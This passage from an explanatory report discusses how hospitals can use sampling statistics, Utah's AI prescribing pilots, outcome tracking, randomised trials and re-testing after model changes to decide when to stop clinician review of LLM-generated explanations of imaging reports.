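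This may have happened in one of the paper's examples. A lung CT report said the appearance was "probably asthma". The explanation told the patient "you might have asthma or another breathing condition", and added that doctors might need to watch for infections in future. The physician and the trained GPT-4o both marked the invented advice as a moderate risk, but neither listed the change from "probably" to "might". This kind of change matters for an indeterminate finding, although some physicians would call this one a fair paraphrase.

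A hospital therefore needs a rule for disagreements between clinicians before it starts. In the shoulder MRI study, the error rate depended heavily on the rule used. When a hospital is deciding whether to stop reviewing, it seems safer to count an explanation as faulty if either of two clinicians objects, and then have a third clinician look at it. If the clinicians disagree about what a phrase in the report meant, the hospital can ask the radiologist who wrote it.

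### How many clean explanations are enough?

After release, clinicians can check a random sample of the explanations that nobody reviewed. Suppose they check *n* of them and find no clinically significant error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution to:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three, and it means that after *n* clean checks, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

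| Clean explanations checked | True rate is below about | Errors a day that this still allows, per 1,000 explanations | Checking time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 | 3.3 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 100 hours |

Finding no errors in 100 explanations proves very little, because at the pooled error rate of 0.9%, a sample of that size would have no errors about 40% of the time. A sample of 500 would have none only about 1% of the time, so 500 checks without an error would be good evidence that the hospital's error rate is below the average in published studies.

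A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so one error in 500 explanations allows a true rate of up to about 0.95%, no better than the pooled average. The hospital should also fix the sample size in advance, because if it keeps sampling until it gets 500 clean explanations in a row, it may eventually get them by chance.

The rule also holds only if the clinicians notice every serious error in the sample, and they probably won't. If they catch 60%, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, and the hospital needs 5,000 clean checks to get below 0.1%. If they catch a third, as in the portal message experiment, it needs 9,000. Planted-error tests can measure the catch rate. Having two clinicians check each sampled explanation would also help, and takes much less time than having two check every explanation.

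### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is relaxing review in stages in a different area of medicine. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan:

1. Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
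2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. A physician then checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same stages with slightly different terms, including one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last.

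By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 100 patients would show that the serious error rate is below 3%, and finding none in 500 would show that it is below 0.6%. If the AI treated 300 patients a month, the 10% sample in the sampling stage would give 30 checks a month. Collecting 3,000 would take more than eight years, but the pilot lasts one year. Reviewing every side effect will probably reveal more than the sample does.

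To move to the next stage, Nolla Health needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The agreement target is fairly loose, since five disagreements in 100 cases are consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

The thresholds of 100 and 500 may be reasonable for acne, but a hospital that used them for imaging explanations would be applying them to a riskier task. The acne AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs, which limits the harm a bad choice can do. An LLM explaining a scan can write anything, and a falsely reassuring sentence about a lung nodule could delay a cancer diagnosis.

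Utah has asked for more evidence in a pilot where the company Legion's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests in advance, with more than 98% agreement, and the next 1,000 afterwards, with more than 99% agreement. If all 1,250 were free of serious errors, the true rate of such errors would be below about 0.24%.

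### Why routine results say little about rare ones

A random sample consists mostly of common cases. If a fifth of a hospital's reports contain an indeterminate finding, 500 randomly chosen explanations will include about 100 of them. If none of the 500 contains an error, the hospital knows that its overall error rate is below 0.6%, but only that the rate for indeterminate findings is below 3%.

For rarer findings, the sample is nearly useless. If one report in 100 describes a nodule like the 8 mm one in the earlier example, the sample will include about five. Five explanations without errors are consistent with a true error rate as high as 45%.

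The solution is to sample each group separately. Similarly, in another Utah pilot, where the company Doctronic's AI renews common prescriptions, a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Thousands of safe renewals of blood pressure tablets therefore can't count as evidence for a different kind of drug. If all 250 renewals in a class had no errors, the error rate for that class would be below 1.2%.

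A hospital could set a target of 500 clean explanations for each group, such as normal X-rays, BI-RADS 3 mammograms and incidental lung nodules, which would take about 17 hours of checking per group. A group with 200 eligible reports a day would reach the target in less than three days, while one with ten a day would take 50 days. The hospital could therefore stop reviewing explanations of normal X-rays well before it had enough evidence to decide about nodules.

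### Which outcomes are worth tracking?

A sample shows whether explanations match the reports. To find out whether patients come to harm, the hospital has to track what happens next.

| Outcome | What to count | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed follow-up | Patients who don't have the recommended scan or biopsy within, for example, a month of the due date | Patients miss appointments for many other reasons |
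| Urgent calls | Same-day calls and emergency visits about a result | Falsely reassured patients call less |
| Complaints | Reports that an explanation was wrong or frightening | Most patients can't tell that an explanation is wrong |
| Corrections | Explanations that a clinician later had to correct | Clinicians can correct only what they see |

Of these outcomes, missed follow-up takes the longest to measure, because the hospital has to wait months until the scan is due. The hospital also needs to interpret the outcomes together, since fewer urgent calls would be a good sign if patients still came back for their scans but a warning sign if they didn't.

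Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published some early monitoring of this kind. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received two monthly reports and knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had graded the cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". A clinician was still approving every request, so the update couldn't show what would happen without approval. The office also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

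The argument continued after the results were published. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In a joint letter, the American College of Physicians argued that clear lines of responsibility and robust oversight must come before any reduction in physician review. An analysis in JAMA Health Forum also called for independent evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Independent evaluation seems right for hospitals too, since a hospital that wants to save review time has an interest in finding few errors.

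### A trial of reviewed and unreviewed release

A randomised trial could show whether dropping clinician review caused a change, which before-and-after figures can't do because staffing, patients and software change too. The hospital would randomly assign half of the patients whose reports recommend follow-up to get an AI explanation immediately, and the other half to get one after a clinician had reviewed it. Both groups would see the radiologist's report at the usual time.

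The main outcome would be whether patients had the recommended follow-up on time. The researchers should also test patients' understanding and record urgent calls. They should count every patient in the assigned group, including those who never open the explanation, because any delay that leads patients to ignore it is a drawback of review. A third group given only the report would show whether an unreviewed explanation is better than none.

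The trial would have to show that unreviewed release isn't much worse, so the researchers must decide in advance how much worse they would accept. If 60% of patients normally attend follow-up and the limit is a drop of five percentage points, the trial needs about 1,200 patients in each group, for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. That drop would mean 60 more missed follow-ups in a group that size. Some clinicians would reasonably consider that too many, and a stricter limit would require a much larger trial.

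To protect patients during the trial, clinicians could read the unreviewed explanations a day later and correct any dangerous ones, as in the second stage of the acne pilot. But this would hide some of the harm that the trial is meant to measure, so the results would support immediate release only with next-day review.

### What happens when the model changes?

Evidence from sampling applies to a specific model and prompt, used on one hospital's reports. Strictly speaking, the count of explanations without errors restarts at zero when the vendor replaces the model. The old results are still a reason to expect the new model to do well, but they can't rule out a new kind of error.

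An upgraded model needs its own test. Among the Stanford judges, extra training raised GPT-4o's overall score but made it miss more unsafe texts. Similarly, a new version of the model that writes the explanations could produce clearer text but leave out more of the words that convey how certain a finding is.

A hospital can do much of the testing before it switches to a new model. It could keep a fixed set of difficult reports, including many indeterminate findings and past failures, and have clinicians compare the old and new models' explanations of each. If the new model does at least as well, the hospital could release its explanations of routine results without review and go back to reviewing those of indeterminate results until a new sample has no errors. The same test is needed when the prompt changes or when the reports change, such as when a new edition of Lung-RADS uses different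 labels.

This only works if the hospital knows about the change, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice. Utah's acne agreement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires any amendment to the company's safety protocol to be in writing and signed by every party. A hospital could apply the same rule to new models. Slides from the State of Utah also list oversight across a model's lifecycle as one option for regulating medical AI.

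Repeated testing takes much less clinician time than reviewing every explanation. If the model changed four times a year and clinicians checked 3,000 explanations each time, the checks would take about 400 hours a year. Reviewing every explanation at a hospital with 1,000 reports a day would take about 12,000 hours a year.

The hospital should avoid updating the judge at the same time as the model that writes the explanations. If both changed together and the number of flags fell, the hospital couldn't tell whether the explanations had improved or the judge was missing more errors.
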